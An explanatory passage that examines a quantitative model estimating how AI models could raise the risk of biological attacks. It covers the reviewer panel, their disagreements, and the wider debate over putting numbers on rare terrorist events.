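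A more elaborate network gives researchers specific claims to check, but it doesn't make the experts' conversions more accurate. In cybersecurity, researchers could compare the estimated success rate at a given stage with the results of authorised attacks on companies that volunteer, and then correct the estimate.

### Eleven reviewers

Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to check his model of biological attacks. He advised them to spend about five hours on it, and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. They gave a range for each parameter, saw the result the model calculated from those ranges, and then gave a final estimate, which could differ from that result. Afterwards they saw a summary of everyone's answers and could change their own.

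| | Chance of an epidemic per year, today | With both thresholds crossed | Deaths per year, today | With both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median reviewer | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Median expert | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

These figures are close for such an uncertain subject, but the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning and numbers. He acknowledges that this made them better informed than people answering without preparation, but that his estimates may have influenced theirs. The superforecasters had also taken part in the larger survey behind *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which Righetti co-wrote and used to set several of his parameters. Participants in that survey hadn't seen his estimates, but because his model relies partly on the survey, it can't independently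 confirm theirs.

The medians also obscure how much the reviewers disagreed. On several parameters, two reviewers gave 90% ranges that didn't overlap, so at least one must miss the true value. The experts expected the number of people able to make and use a virus to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti's estimate of 89,000 to 981,000.

If all eleven had instead worked alone and reached the same answer, that would show that the estimate is reliable, meaning that different people arrive at it. Predictive validity requires comparing the estimate with what happens, and the reviewers' estimates are only more forecasts. Such forecasts can be wrong. Virologists' forecasts for the laboratory trial, for example, were far too high.

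Checking the headline probability would take far too long, because a statistician could reject an estimate of 1% a year at the usual 0.05 significance level only after about 300 years without an epidemic.

### The dispute over putting numbers on rare attacks

Critics have argued for years that this kind of risk assessment doesn't suit terrorism, as Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox do in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a paper that GovAI cites. Unlike a faulty valve in a power station, an attacker can read about a new defence and switch to another method. The parameters therefore influence each other in ways that multiplying fixed numbers leaves out. For this reason, Righetti doubled the share of people he assumed would try, but he had to guess the size of the effect.

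Another objection is that similar models can support opposite conclusions. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached very different views of the risk of nuclear terrorism, and two scientists did the same for laboratory accidents. If the answer depends mainly on who chooses the inputs, the calculation may do little more than make an opinion look like a measurement. People also struggle to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, a difference that changes this model's estimate of deaths tenfold.

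A precise estimate can mislead when someone compares it with a fixed limit. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, and notes that this would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The median reviewer's figures give 6,000 additional deaths, valued at about $53 billion. Both estimates reach "thousands of deaths", but a regulator with a limit of $100 billion would make opposite decisions depending on whose medians it used, even though the estimates' ranges are too wide to tell them apart in practice.

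Defenders reply that a developer has to decide about safeguards whether or not anyone writes down a probability. A developer that releases an AI model without safeguards has in effect judged the risk to be small enough, and outsiders can't see why. A written risk model lets outsiders find the assumption they reject and replace it, and Righetti has put an interactive version online so they can. He accepts much of the criticism, so he keeps the risk model simple and includes several pages of argument beside the numbers. Other researchers he cites recommend "semi-quantitative" assessments for the same reason.

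The reply is a convincing defence of writing the assumptions down, but a weaker defence of relying on the final number. Using the ratio of the risks in two scenarios is safer than quoting either risk alone, because the chance that an attack spreads and the number of deaths are the same in both scenarios and cancel out. With the table values, crossing both thresholds multiplies the annual risk by about 7, whatever those two parameters are.

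Even that ratio depends on who would attempt an attack. In Righetti's baseline, people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the attacks, and AI helps them least. If they were ten times as likely to attempt an attack as he assumes, which is the top of his range, the present risk would be much higher, and crossing the thresholds would multiply it by only 2.7. To estimate how much a new model affects the risk, a policymaker would need to know how likely trained biologists are to attempt an attack, which tests of the model can't measure.
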